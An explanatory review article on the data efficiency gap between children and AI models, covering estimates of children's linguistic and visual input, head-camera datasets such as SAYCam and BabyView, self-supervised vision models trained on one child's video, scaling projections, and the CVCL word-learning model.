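# What models trained on a single child's experience reveal about the data efficiency gap

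## How much data a child gets, and how it is recorded

By their third birthday most children recognise the things around them, understand hundreds of words and speak in short sentences. AI systems can do all of this too, but they learn it from far more data. The data efficiency gap is the difference between how much experience a child needs to learn an ability and how much training data an AI system needs to learn it. Since 2020 several research groups have looked for its causes by training neural networks only on what one child saw or heard, recorded by a camera on the child's head or by cameras and microphones around the home. The results bear on an old question in psychology, how much of children's knowledge is innate, and on a newer one in AI, whether machines could learn from much less data than they now use.

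Both questions need some measure of the gap, and its size depends heavily on the unit.

### Words, hours and bytes

The usual estimate, in words, comes from *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), by the Stanford psychologist Michael C. Frank. His upper bound for the speech around a child is about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. In homes with little talk, the figure is nearer 100,000 a month, or 6 million by five. A 20-year-old who has read two or three books a week for much of their life may have taken in 400 million words. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was trained on about 500 billion tokens (words, punctuation marks and pieces of words), and DeepMind's Chinchilla on about a trillion. Frank concludes that the models get three to five orders of magnitude (1,000 to 100,000 times) more language than people do.

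Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, found a median rate of about 3,520 words an hour in recordings of speech around eight American infants. At 3,500 words an hour for 8 hours a day, a child hears 28,000 words a day and about 10 million a year, close to Frank's upper bound. This estimate is generous, because the hourly rate comes from 20-minute stretches of continuous talk, and the researchers assume eight hours a day only for children of 14 months and older and two hours for the first months. Their transcripts contained between 6 and 27 million words per child, from recordings that ran for 495 to 990 days, so at least one home had well under 10 million words a year.

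Training sets have grown since 2023, and their sizes are harder to pin down because many companies keep them secret. Frank cites a leak that put one industry model at 3.6 trillion tokens. The online notes *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* use a figure of 10 trillion tokens for the large models of 2024. That is about 170,000 or 1.7 million times as much language as a five-year-old has received, depending on which of Frank's two totals is used. This fits the newer range in the abstract of Frank's 2025 talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, which puts the gap at three to four orders of magnitude at least, and sometimes six. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 10 million words a year, that comes to roughly 0.9 trillion words,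 about the size of Chinchilla's corpus. Getting through 10 trillion tokens would take closer to a million years.

The ratio of a model's word count to a child's does not quite measure the gap as defined above, because the two learners end up with different abilities. A frontier model of 2026 writes software and proves theorems, which no five-year-old does. Frank instead compares models with adults, who could pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models at the time, despite having heard and read at least a thousand times fewer words than the models. Another approach is to limit a model to the amount of data a child gets and see what it can learn, as studies that train on a single child's experience do.

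Measured in hours of visual experience, a toddler gets more data than video models do, at least those trained on public collections. A child who is awake for about 10 hours a day has had some 9,000 hours of it by age two and a half. Kinetics-700, a standard set of YouTube clips for training video models, holds 1,330 hours, according to Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*. But the toddler gets far fewer labels. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) point out in *The BabyView dataset* that the breakthrough systems in image classification needed millions of labelled pictures.

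Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of the company AMI Labs, estimates a child's data in bytes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he says the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. A child who is awake 16 hours a day for four years is awake for 84 million seconds, and so receives roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes. LeCun puts the text that a language model trains on at 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read. The child has therefore received at least 50 times as much data, and LeCun infers that most human knowledge comes from watching and acting on the world, with only a small part coming from language.

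The 20-megabyte figure is the weak point. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both, and adds that the information content is probably orders of magnitude lower still. With 2 megabytes a second and 10 waking hours a day, which is more realistic for a child, the four-year-old's total drops to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. LeCun's own newer comparison, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, puts all the text on the internet at 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and four years of vision at about the same.

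Even if the byte counts are equal, the argument has some force, since it shows that a child is hardly short of input. But a byte of video is a poor equivalent for a byte of text, because one frame of a kitchen is nearly the same as the next, whereas text has already been compressed by the people who wrote it. LeCun grants part of this in LeCun and Manyika (2026, *Learning Abstractions*), remarking that learning from raw video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text. The byte count measures how much reaches the eye, not how much of it a learner can use.

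### Distinct data and repeated passes

All the figures so far count distinct data, meaning each word or second of video once. A network can also train on the same material repeatedly, and engineers call each complete pass an epoch. Long and colleagues trained a small language model on 1.7 million words of transcripts for up to 20 epochs, so it processed as many as 34 million words.

The difference between distinct words and total words processed matters for any claim that a model learned "from a child's amount of data". The speech model that Raviv and colleagues trained on one home's recordings learned few words from a single pass. It needed about 25 to 30 rounds of exposure a day, most of them replays of speech from earlier days. At that rate, ten million words a year become 250 to 300 million words processed. Children may do something comparable, since there is evidence that brains reactivate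 recent experience during sleep, but nobody has counted how often. A model can therefore match a child in distinct data while doing a very different amount of processing, so a comparison should state both numbers.

### Three collections of recordings

To train a model on one child, somebody has to record one child for a long time. Three collections supply nearly all the material.

| Collection | Children | Recorder | Total | Per child |
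|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 3, from 6 to 32 months | Camera on a headband | About 470 to 500 hours | 137 to 221 hours |
| BabyView | 31 families, from 5 months to 3 years | Camera on a safety helmet | 868 hours | 28 hours on average |
| First 1,000 Days | 17, in 15 homes, from early infancy | Fixed cameras and microphones | About 1.18 million hours, summed over all devices | 1,460 to 6,169 hours with child and speech both present (8 homes) |

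SAYCam is the oldest of the three datasets and the source of data for most single-child models. *SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes how three families recorded video with a small camera on their infant's forehead for about two hours a week over roughly two years. The families planned two sessions a week, one at a fixed time and one at a random time, each lasting until the battery died, usually after 60 to 80 minutes. The video is egocentric, meaning it is filmed from the child's viewpoint, and it often shows the child's hands, a parent's face or the floor. Every month, the parents also marked the words their child knew on a checklist called the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories (CDI), which researchers can compare with a model's vocabulary.

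When a child refused to wear the camera, the parents placed it nearby, so some of the footage is third-person. The resolution is low and the sound uneven. The sample is also narrow, because all three mothers were psychologists, none of the children had siblings during the recordings, and all three families spoke only English. Child S, whose footage most single-child models use, grew up near Adelaide and was diagnosed with autism at three, after the recordings ended. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* cites earlier research that found little difference between caregivers' input to autistic and typically developing toddlers.

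Published totals for SAYCam differ. The paper that introduced it gives "more than 415 hours" in one place and "well over 500 hr" in another. For child S, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, count 221 hours, while Orhan and colleagues in 2024 count 194. The two papers agree on the other children, giving 141 hours for child A and 137 for child Y. For S, *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses 194 hours, and *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* uses 221. This report uses 194 hours for child S, except where a paper reports training on a different amount.

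Either total is a small fraction of a childhood. At 10 waking hours a day, child S was awake for about 7,300 hours between the first recording at 6 months and the last at 30 months, so 194 hours of video covers under 3% of that time. Orhan and colleagues assume 12 waking hours a day and equate the 194 hours to 16 days of visual experience, two orders of magnitude less than a child has had by age four or five. The best-known model of word learning trained on only 61 hours of child S's video, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) repeat this figure in *EgoBabyVLM*. Child S was awake for about 5,800 hours in those 19 months, so the model's video covers roughly 1% of them. Comparisons between such a model and child S need to account for the other 99% of the child's waking hours.

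BabyView addresses several criticisms of SAYCam. Long and colleagues fixed a GoPro upright on a child's safety helmet, which gives a vertical view of 100 degrees and captures an adult's face and the toy in the child's hand in the same picture. The camera also records head motion. Thirty-one families recorded 868 hours, and the collection is still growing. (Lin and colleagues count 863 hours in the first release, 673 of them with speech.) BabyView has more families than SAYCam but less footage of each child, 28 hours on average, although a few families recorded far more. The families are still unusual. In 24 of the 31, at least one parent has a graduate degree, and seven are families of researchers in cognitive development.

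Speech in these homes is hard for software to transcribe. Long and colleagues found about 35 errors for every 100 words overall, and more errors than words in the youngest children's own speech. Studies of words in BabyView therefore tend to use a subset. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), for example, draws on two releases but includes only monolingual English families, which leaves 325 hours of speech from 19 children.

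*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) recorded children with devices installed in their homes, which gives denser recordings but not the child's viewpoint. Each of the 15 homes had 4 to 14 cameras and microphones in its main living areas, running 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. The reported total of 1.18 million hours counts every device separately, so an hour in a room with three devices counts as three hours. For the eight homes whose recordings the team has fully processed, the recorded time without that overlap is about 4,800 to 12,300 hours per home.

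Most of that is empty rooms and silence. Software first looks for minutes with motion and speech, then checks whether the infant is in the room, and finally keeps the transcript from the room where the infant most probably was. When checked against human judgments, the procedure found 90% of the minutes with both infant and speech, and 76% of the minutes it selected were correct. The transcripts differ from a human's on about half the words, but two human transcribers disagree with each other almost as often. Background talk in a busy house is often only partly audible.

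Raviv and colleagues based the project on the view that sparse samples misrepresent a household's speech. Their evidence is that word frequencies follow the same overall curve in every home, but the particular words that are common differ considerably between homes, and sparse sampling misses those differences. If so, two hours a week may be a biased sample as well as a small one. However, a microphone on the wall records what the family said but not what the child was looking at. No existing collection has both the child's view and most of the child's day.

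### What such training can show

Nearly all the models in this field use self-supervised learning, which trains a network on tasks made from the raw data itself, with no human labels. For text, the task is usually to predict the next word. For video, it is often to fill in missing patches after most of a clip has been hidden. A related method, contrastive learning, trains the network to represent matching pairs similarly, such as an image and the words spoken with it, and mismatched pairs differently. These methods appeal to developmental researchers because a child gets a stream of sights and sounds but very few labels.

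Every learner has some inductive bias, which is anything in its design that makes it favour some conclusions over others before it sees data. For example, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) trained networks on the assumption that the important things in a scene change slowly. This is a mild bias that isn't specific to particular objects such as cats or cups. An inductive bias that a child has from birth is called an innate prior. It can be knowledge, such as an expectation that objects persist when out of sight, or learning machinery, such as the wiring of the brain and the order in which its parts mature.

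When a network with only generic biases learns an ability from one child's recordings, this shows that the ability can be learned from those data, but not that children learn it in the same way. Orhan, Gupta and Lake aimed to measure what is "learnable in principle", and did not require their algorithms to be psychologically or biologically plausible. Failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the network, the training objective, or missing data, since no camera recorded 97% or more of the child's experience.

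Proposed explanations for the gap include innate knowledge and better learning methods. Frank attributes innate knowledge to evolution, which may have equipped infants with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or at least with constraints that make such knowledge form quickly. The child's brain may also extract more from each hour of experience than current training procedures do. Lin and colleagues have set up a public challenge based on this idea, in which every entrant trains on the same 863 hours of BabyView and may change only the algorithm.

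The third explanation is that children get richer data. They touch, taste and hear the things people are talking about, and much of the speech they get comes from adults who simplify it and respond to what the child does. A text corpus contains none of that, and a head camera records only part of it. The three explanations are compatible, but Frank cautions that some of the gap they are meant to explain may come from the tests, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of support and language models complex ones.

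## Learning to recognise objects from one child's head camera

Infants sort things by sight long before they can name them. At three or four months, after seeing a series of dogs, they prefer to look at a bird. In 2020 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, both then at New York University, began testing whether a network could learn such categories from one child's visual experience. They trained general-purpose networks on child S's video without labels, then measured how much the networks had learned about objects. The first scores were high, and Orhan later projected that larger networks and more video would reach human level, but work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt that projection.

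### Using time as the label

In supervised training, a person labels each picture with a target for the network to predict, such as the word "cat". Orhan and colleagues instead based the targets on when each frame was recorded. They sampled child S's 221 hours of video at five frames a second and cut it into consecutive episodes of 288 seconds, which makes about 2,760 episodes and four million frames. The network received a single frame and had to predict which episode it came from, a method they called temporal classification.

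Training a network to identify which episode a frame came from works because some things in a video change faster than others. As the child's head turns, the viewing angle, the position of a hand and the light on a cup differ from one frame to the next, so they are poor clues to the episode. The room, the people and the toy on the floor tend to stay for minutes. To identify the episode, a network therefore has to ignore what changes quickly and respond to what changes slowly, which is mostly things that people have names for. The researchers also distorted the colours of most frames and turned some grey. By the end of training, the networks picked the right episode for 80 to 85% of frames.

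Accuracy on the later object tests rose with episode length, and the best length was about five minutes. Orhan and colleagues point out that the brain might be able to do something similar, since one theory holds that the hippocampus gives each episode of an animal's day its own distinct code.

### What the linear probe measured

A network trained this way can only assign frames to episodes. To test whether it had also learned about objects, the researchers froze it and added a linear probe. The frozen network turns each frame into 1,280 numbers, called features. The probe learns one weight per feature for each category from labelled examples. It then computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and chooses the category with the highest total. Because this is all the probe can do, it scores well only if the features already separate the categories fairly cleanly.

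The first test used frames from child S's own recordings. Annotators had noted what the child was looking at in about a quarter of the videos. Orhan and colleagues took the most common categories, dropped "mom" and "book" because they had far more frames than the rest, and cleaned the others by hand. This left about 58,000 frames in 26 categories, such as cat, chair, foot and car seat. They trained the probe on half of the frames and tested it on the other half. Frames a second apart are nearly identical, so a test frame often had a near-copy among the training frames. A harder version of the test kept only one frame in ten.

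The second test, Toybox, consists of videos of 360 objects from 12 categories, mostly toys, being turned and moved in front of a camera. In its harder version, the probe trained on 27 objects from each category and had to classify the other three.

Temporal classification beat two contrastive methods in every condition. In some it even beat the same kind of network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. An untrained network did poorly. The networks trained on children A and Y also did well on frames from child S's home, which they had not seen in training, so the features they learned were useful beyond the home they came from.

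Recognising ImageNet's own photographs was much harder. With a probe trained on ImageNet's labels, the child S network got 20.9% right, against 18.1% for child A, 17.6% for child Y, 1.2% for an untrained network and 0.1% for chance. Maps of the image regions that drove the answer "cat" usually covered the cat and much of its surroundings, so the network may have relied partly on where cats tend to be.

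### Networks with fewer built-in assumptions

The 2020 network was convolutional. Such a network slides small filters across the image, so each early feature depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels. This design in effect builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. A critic could say that this inductive bias accounts for some of the performance usually credited to the child's experience.

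Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, therefore relied mainly on vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. The codes that mark each patch's position started out random, so the network had to learn from the video which patches were neighbours. Both kinds of network are still built on the assumptions that complex features are made from simple ones and that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

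The study compared four transformer architectures, with 21 to 306 million parameters, with a convolutional network of 25 million. It also compared three self-supervised methods. DINO runs two copies of a network on differently distorted versions of one frame and trains the first copy to match the second, whose weights are a running average of the first's. Mugs combines this with contrastive learning. A masked autoencoder hides 75% of a frame's patches and predicts their pixels from the rest. DINO did best across nine tests, followed by Mugs and the masked autoencoder.

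All the architectures scored about the same except the smallest transformer, which did worse. So a few hundred hours of a child's video are enough for a network to learn the spatial structure that is built into a convolutional network, and evolution would not need to supply it. But the smallest transformer was also the closest in size to the convolutional network, and the transformers that scored about as well had more than three times as many parameters. The built-in structure may still reduce the number of parameters a network needs.

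The training method also builds in human assumptions. DINO treats a cropped, flipped or recoloured copy of a frame as the same as the original because a person decided that those differences should not count. *Position* (2026) argues more generally that human supervision enters "unsupervised" vision models through their data and learning objectives. The masked autoencoder, which uses only crops and flips, ranked last.

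To test whether a child's footage is special, Orhan and Lake trained the same transformer with DINO on other video of similar length. One set was 200 hours of YouTube clips from Kinetics-700, which last under ten seconds each and vary widely in content. Another was 200 hours of adults' head-camera recordings from Ego4D, which has about four hours per person, so the sample covers roughly 50 people. The scores below are percentages of the score of a network trained with DINO on all of ImageNet, averaged over the nine tests.

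| Training data | Amount | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all | 1.28 million photographs | 100 |
| Kinetics-700 clips | 200 hours | 74.5 |
| Children S, A and Y together | 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S | 194 hours | 69.7 |
| ImageNet, a tenth | About 128,000 photographs | 69.7 |
| Child A | 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Ego4D, adults | 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y | 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (untrained network) | – | 18.6 |

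The standard errors are 6 to 8 points for all the trained networks below the top row, so the order of the middle rows means little. Video from one child's home worked about as well as video from the lives of some 50 adults, and training on more varied YouTube video added only about five points. The 70% figure is a share of the ImageNet-trained network's score, but even an untrained network scores 18.6. Measured from that baseline, training on child S's video closed about 63% of the gap to the ImageNet-trained network.

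The child-trained networks did not clearly separate objects from their backgrounds, and they responded more to surroundings and surface detail than the ImageNet-trained network did. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, and Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner may need to see objects against many different backgrounds. They also trained networks to generate images and had them fill in the bottom half of a picture from the top half. The network trained on child S usually got colour, texture and rough outline right, but it was bad at details such as a dog's legs. Orhan and Lake conclude that strong innate biases, such as an ability to segment objects, may be unnecessary. They leave open whether more data alone would bring a network to human level.

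### What motion adds

All of these networks processed still frames one at a time. In 2024 Orhan and colleagues trained a network on clips of child S's video, each 16 frames and 4.3 seconds long. The method, a spatiotemporal masked autoencoder, divides a clip into 2,048 blocks, each 14 pixels square and two frames deep, hides 90% of them at random, and trains the network to predict the missing pixels. The network can improve its predictions by using where an object was a moment earlier and how it was moving.

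The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network on 10 or 50 labelled clips per action and tested it on Something-Something-V2 and Kinetics. In Something-Something-V2, people perform 174 set actions with varying objects, such as pouring something until it overflows, so recognising the object is little help. A still-frame network trained on the same footage did substantially worse on this collection. The gap was much smaller on Kinetics, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action. On both collections, the network trained on child S roughly matched one trained on 200 hours of Kinetics. On Something-Something-V2, it did worse on ten simple actions that most 30-month-olds have words for than on the rest (56% against 64%), perhaps because "opening something" covers more varied scenes than "twisting something wet until water comes out".

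Training on clips also improved recognition of objects in photographs. After fine-tuning on 2% of ImageNet's labels, the video network scored 69% and a still-frame network trained on the same footage scored 57%. On distorted versions of the photographs, the scores were 34% and 30%. The gains were largest for stylised pictures and sketches, which suggests that the video network relied more on shape and less on texture. The video method hid 90% of each frame during training and the still-frame method hid 80%, which may explain some of the difference.

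### Extrapolating to years of experience

Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, made the first estimate of how well these methods would do with years of video. He combined 1,301 hours of head-camera video and films, trained networks on all of it and on smaller fractions, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of hours. For comparison, two trained people had classified ImageNet photographs after studying 13 labelled examples per category. With five guesses per photograph, they had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%, so Orhan set human-level accuracy at 90%. With the same 13 examples per category, the networks reached about 43%. Extending the fitted line, he estimated that they would need about a million years of video to reach human level with temporal classification, and more than a billion with DINO.

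Two years later his answer was very different. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, trained 78 masked autoencoders on up to 4,971 hours of video, three-quarters of it from Ego4D and a tenth from SAYCam. This time he also varied the size of the network and the resolution of the frames, because the earlier networks were far smaller than the visual brain and their images far coarser than the retina's. He fitted one formula to all the results:

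accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁)(a₂ log d + b₂)(a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the hours of video, d the number of parameters, r the number of pixels per frame, and the a's and b's are constants fitted to the data. Since the three factors multiply, increasing one increases the benefit of raising the others. The best network Orhan trained reached 71.4%. According to the formula, quadrupling n, d and r would raise this to 93.6%. That network would have 2.5 billion parameters and train on 20,000 hours of video at 952 × 952 pixels. Orhan counts 20,000 hours as 2.3 years of continuous viewing, which is about five and a half years for a child awake ten hours a day.

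The two estimates are consistent. When Orhan kept the network small and the resolution low and increased only the hours of data, he again estimated a million years or more. The whole improvement comes from increasing network size and image resolution along with the amount of data.

The 93.6% projection is doubtful for several reasons. It assumes about 26 labelled examples per category. With 13, the number the human participants studied, the projection is 83.5%, which is below human level. The formula also has no upper limit, and one more doubling of all three quantities would put accuracy above 100%. The gains must therefore slow at some point, and the data cannot show where. Orhan got broadly similar projections from two other formulas, but he fitted them to the same 78 networks.

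In *HVM-1*, Orhan (2024) later ran a partial test by training video networks on the same 4,971 hours. The networks scored 70.7% on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels and 77.3% at 448 × 448, against 66.5% and 71.0% for still-frame networks of the same size. Higher resolution and training on video rather than still frames both raised accuracy. On action recognition, the video networks also scored above the trend that Orhan and colleagues had fitted to child S's video, possibly because the larger collection is more varied.

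More hours of video improved object recognition only slightly. The video network trained on 194 hours of child S had scored 69% on the same ImageNet test, at the same size and a lower resolution, so about 25 times as much video added less than two points. The comparison is rough, because the training schedules and kinds of footage differed, but it goes against the idea that these networks mainly need more hours of video. HVM-1 also did not test the projection itself, because neither the amount of video nor the size of the network had grown since 2023.

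### The labels inside the probe

Every score so far depends on labels supplied after training. The probe for child S's home used up to 29,000 labelled frames, and the probe for ImageNet used 1.28 million labelled photographs. Parents name things for a child, but no infant hears a million pictures named one by one. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure ecologically implausible because each new task needs its own readout trained on labelled data.

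With the same labels and the same kind of probe, an untrained network gets 1.2% on ImageNet and the child S network gets 20.9%. Defenders of the method usually conclude that the probe is too simple to produce this score by itself, and that nearly all of it comes from what the network learned from the video. The comparison does show that the features hold a good deal of information about objects. But it doesn't show that the network can use that information without labels and a probe, as a three-month-old does when it looks longer at the bird.

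Orhan's 2021 estimates depend heavily on the labels used to test the network. He estimated that temporal classification, fine-tuned with 13 labels per category, would need about 900,000 years of video to reach human level. Doubling the labels cut the estimate to 6,400 years, and with a linear probe trained on all of ImageNet's labels, it was 3.9 years. The network and the video were the same in each case, so the choice of readout alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than 200,000. Orhan remarked that it is unclear what a linear probe would mean for a human.

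Some of the evidence needs no labels. Orhan and Lake used the child S network's features to find the ten photographs most similar to a given one, and these often showed related things. For a photograph of an elephant, the mistaken matches included other mammals. The untrained network's matches mostly shared the photograph's overall colour. The evidence for actions is weaker. The 2024 video network's features showed little grouping by action until it was fine-tuned on labelled clips. Newer models that predict video can answer some visual questions without a labelled probe, and a later section describes one trained on a single child.

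### Findings from 2025 and 2026

A second objection is that the networks trained on shuffled frames, often going through the same video many times, whereas a child lives through each day once and in order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that these repeated passes undermine any conclusion about children. Jiang, Yang and colleagues responded in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) by training a system on child S's video and the speech in it in a single chronological pass. The system stored up to 60% of the video in memory and replayed parts of what it had stored. It built on Yang and Ren's *Memory Storyboard* (2025), a similar method for video alone.

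With a linear probe on labelled frames from child S's home, the system scored 45.7%, compared with 60.2% for a network trained on shuffled data for 400 passes and 18.4% for one pass in order without replay. Learning in order is thus possible, but the score was about 15 points lower than with shuffled data, even with a large memory, and the older scores probably overstate what a network could learn from the video as the child experienced it.

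Other groups have tried to make the input more like an infant's. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) started training with blurred, grey images and gradually added sharpness and colour, as happens in an infant's first months. When followed by standard training, this improved object recognition and depth perception, including when the training video came from infants' head cameras. *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2025) kept the centre of each frame sharp and blurred the edges, as the eye does, and got better object features. *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) combined a focus on central vision with the slowness idea behind temporal classification. With five months' worth of simulated experience from Ego4D, the combination produced features that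 better reflected objects' meaning. All three results suggest that some of an infant's advantage lies in how the eye and its development filter the input, which would be innate machinery that involves no innate knowledge of objects.

Self-supervised networks trained on children's video still do much worse than similar ones trained on curated images, according to Aw and colleagues. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*. They trained DINOv3, a successor of DINO, on all of a newer BabyView release, about 2,700 hours from 51 children, and compared it with versions trained on 1.7 billion internet images. Both kinds of network sorted clean photographs of common objects almost perfectly. Each then served as the fixed visual part of a model that learned words from children's footage. With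 the best internet-trained network, the model picked the right photograph for a word 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With the child-trained networks, it scored far lower at every amount of data, which revealed a weakness on pictures from cluttered homes that had not shown up in the test on clean photographs.

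## Matching words to things from 61 hours of video

A child who can tell a ball from a cat still has to learn which of them people call "ball". Parents seldom hold up one object and name it. When a father asks "do you want the ball?", a rug, a window and a cat may also be in view, and "ball" could refer to any of them, or to a colour or an action. Even so, babies begin to connect words with things at six to nine months, and by 18 to 24 months they understand about 300 words on average, most of them nouns.

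One explanation is cross-situational word learning, in which the child keeps track of what is in view each time a word comes up. A single occasion is ambiguous, but over dozens of them a ball is the thing most often in view when people say "ball". Adults and children can learn words this way in the laboratory, but whether it works at home is disputed. Frank and colleagues note that the evidence from natural scenes is mixed, and that clutter limits how much even a perfect learner could work out. In rival theories, the child starts with more, such as an assumption that different words have different meanings or an ability to work out what the speaker intends.

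Older computer models could not settle the dispute because researchers gave them symbols. A model might receive the words "look", "a", "ball" along with the list BALL, SHOE, so a person had already picked the objects out of the scene. Vong and Lake (2022) instead used neural networks that learn from images, and report in *Cross-situational word learning with multimodal neural networks* that these matched human accuracy on laboratory tasks after a single pass through the data. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (*Science*, 2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to child S's home videos.

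### How CVCL learns

Their model, CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning), trained on 61 hours of video, which yielded about 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child, or 225,000 words. Each utterance came with the frames recorded around that moment, 600,000 in all. Vong and colleagues estimate that the transcripts hold 0.8% to 2.2% of the words the child heard over the 19 months of recording.

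CVCL has an image network and a language network. The image network is convolutional and was first trained without labels on child S's video alone. The researchers then froze all of it except a last layer that converts its output into 512 numbers. The language network is little more than a table of 512 numbers for each word. It represents an utterance by averaging the numbers of its words, so "the cat wants the dog" and "the dog wants the cat" come out identical. Every frame and utterance thus becomes a vector with 512 entries. The cosine similarity of two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how nearly they point in the same direction.

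Training adjusts the word table and the image network's last layer to reduce a contrastive loss. This is a number that falls as each frame becomes more similar to its own utterance than to the other utterances in the same small batch. For a batch of N pairs, with vᵢ the vector of frame i and uᵢ the vector of its utterance, both scaled to length 1:

frame loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ·uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·uⱼ / τ) ]

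The product vᵢ·uⱼ is the cosine similarity of frame i and utterance j. The fraction in square brackets is the share of frame i's total similarity score that goes to its own utterance. If this share were 1 for every frame, the loss would be 0. The temperature τ is 0.07, which is small enough that modest differences in similarity change the shares a lot. An utterance loss compares each utterance with all N frames in the same way, and the total loss is the average of the two.

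Suppose a batch holds three pairs. The similarities below are invented, and the matching pairs lie on the diagonal.

| Frame | "you want the ball" | "there's the cat" | "Daddy's home soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a rug | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cat on a rug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Kitchen table | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the ball frame, dividing the three similarities by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2. The right utterance gets 72.7 of the 94.2 total, or 77%, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that share, 0.26. The cat frame has the same loss. The kitchen frame is equally similar to all three utterances, so its own utterance gets a third of the total, and its loss is 1.10. The average loss over the three frames is 0.54. The utterance loss is also 0.54, because the table is symmetric.

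If training raises the similarity of the ball frame and "you want the ball" to 0.40, that pair's share rises from 77% to 93%. Training also pushes wrong pairs apart in proportion to their shares, so the utterance about the cat is pushed away from the ball frame about four times as strongly as the one about Daddy.

Two-thirds of the loss in this example comes from the third pair, where the words have nothing to do with the picture. The model can reduce that part only by learning an accidental link, such as one between "home" and kitchen tables. Over thousands of utterances, most accidental links weaken because "home" appears with a different scene each time, whereas "ball" keeps appearing with balls. The model is doing cross-situational learning by gradually adjusting vectors, without an explicit list of candidate meanings. The process is slow and repetitive. Vong and Lake's 2025 preprint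 gives the original settings as eight pairs per batch and up to 400 passes through the data.

### The four-picture test

Psychologists often test infants by showing them pictures, saying a word and measuring where they look. Vong and colleagues adapted this test for CVCL. The model receives one word and four images, and picks the image whose vector is most similar to the word's. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test is zero-shot, meaning that CVCL was not trained on the task itself.

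One version of the test used 22 categories of frames from child S's videos, such as ball, crib, stairs and sand. The other used 64 categories of photographs, each showing a single object on a white background, which look very different from the head-camera frames. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each.

| Model | Child S's home, 22 categories | New pictures, 64 categories |
|---|---|---|
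| CVCL | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CVCL trained with utterances shuffled among frames | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| CVCL with an untrained image network | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Linear probe on CVCL's image network | 81.6 | 90.7 |

Shuffling the utterances removed nearly all the learning, so the score depends on words and things occurring together. Changing the model had less effect. A version with a language network that takes word order into account scored 58.9% on the home frames, and one whose image network had no earlier training scored 58.3%.

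CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, learned in a similar way from 400 million captioned pictures on the web, more than 10,000 times as many pairs as CVCL had utterances. Yet CLIP scored only five points higher on frames from child S's home, and CVCL was within five points of it on 11 of the 22 categories. The comparison favors CVCL because the test frames came from the same videos as its training frames and because the categories overlap. A frame labelled "kitchen" may well show a table and a floor. CLIP did poorly on "floor" and "hand", probably because the frames are ambiguous. Vong and colleagues also ran the test on 15 categories chosen not to overlap.

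After training on thousands of these frames with labels, the linear probe did much better than CLIP. With only 1% of those labels, it scored 65.9%, slightly more than CVCL. From this comparison, Vong and colleagues estimate that one direct label is worth at least seven natural utterances containing the word.

CVCL did best on things that look much the same every time, such as cars and cribs, and worst on things that vary, such as toys. It also failed on "hand". In these recordings the adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the word's vector ended up close to the vector for "sand". Averaging within these data would not remove this accidental link, because it was consistent. Maps of the image regions behind the model's choices usually highlighted the right object for "ball" and "car", but for "cat" and "paper" they sometimes highlighted other regions.

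CVCL did much worse on the new pictures. It scored above 50% on 16 of the 64 categories, between 25% and 50% on another 42, and at or below chance on the remaining six. "Ball" came up 481 times in training, but "desk", "fan", "kayak", "crib", "pizza" and "tricycle" came up only three times each. For "butterfly", "bucket", "button" and "spoon", CVCL chose some pictures of the object most of the time and others almost never.

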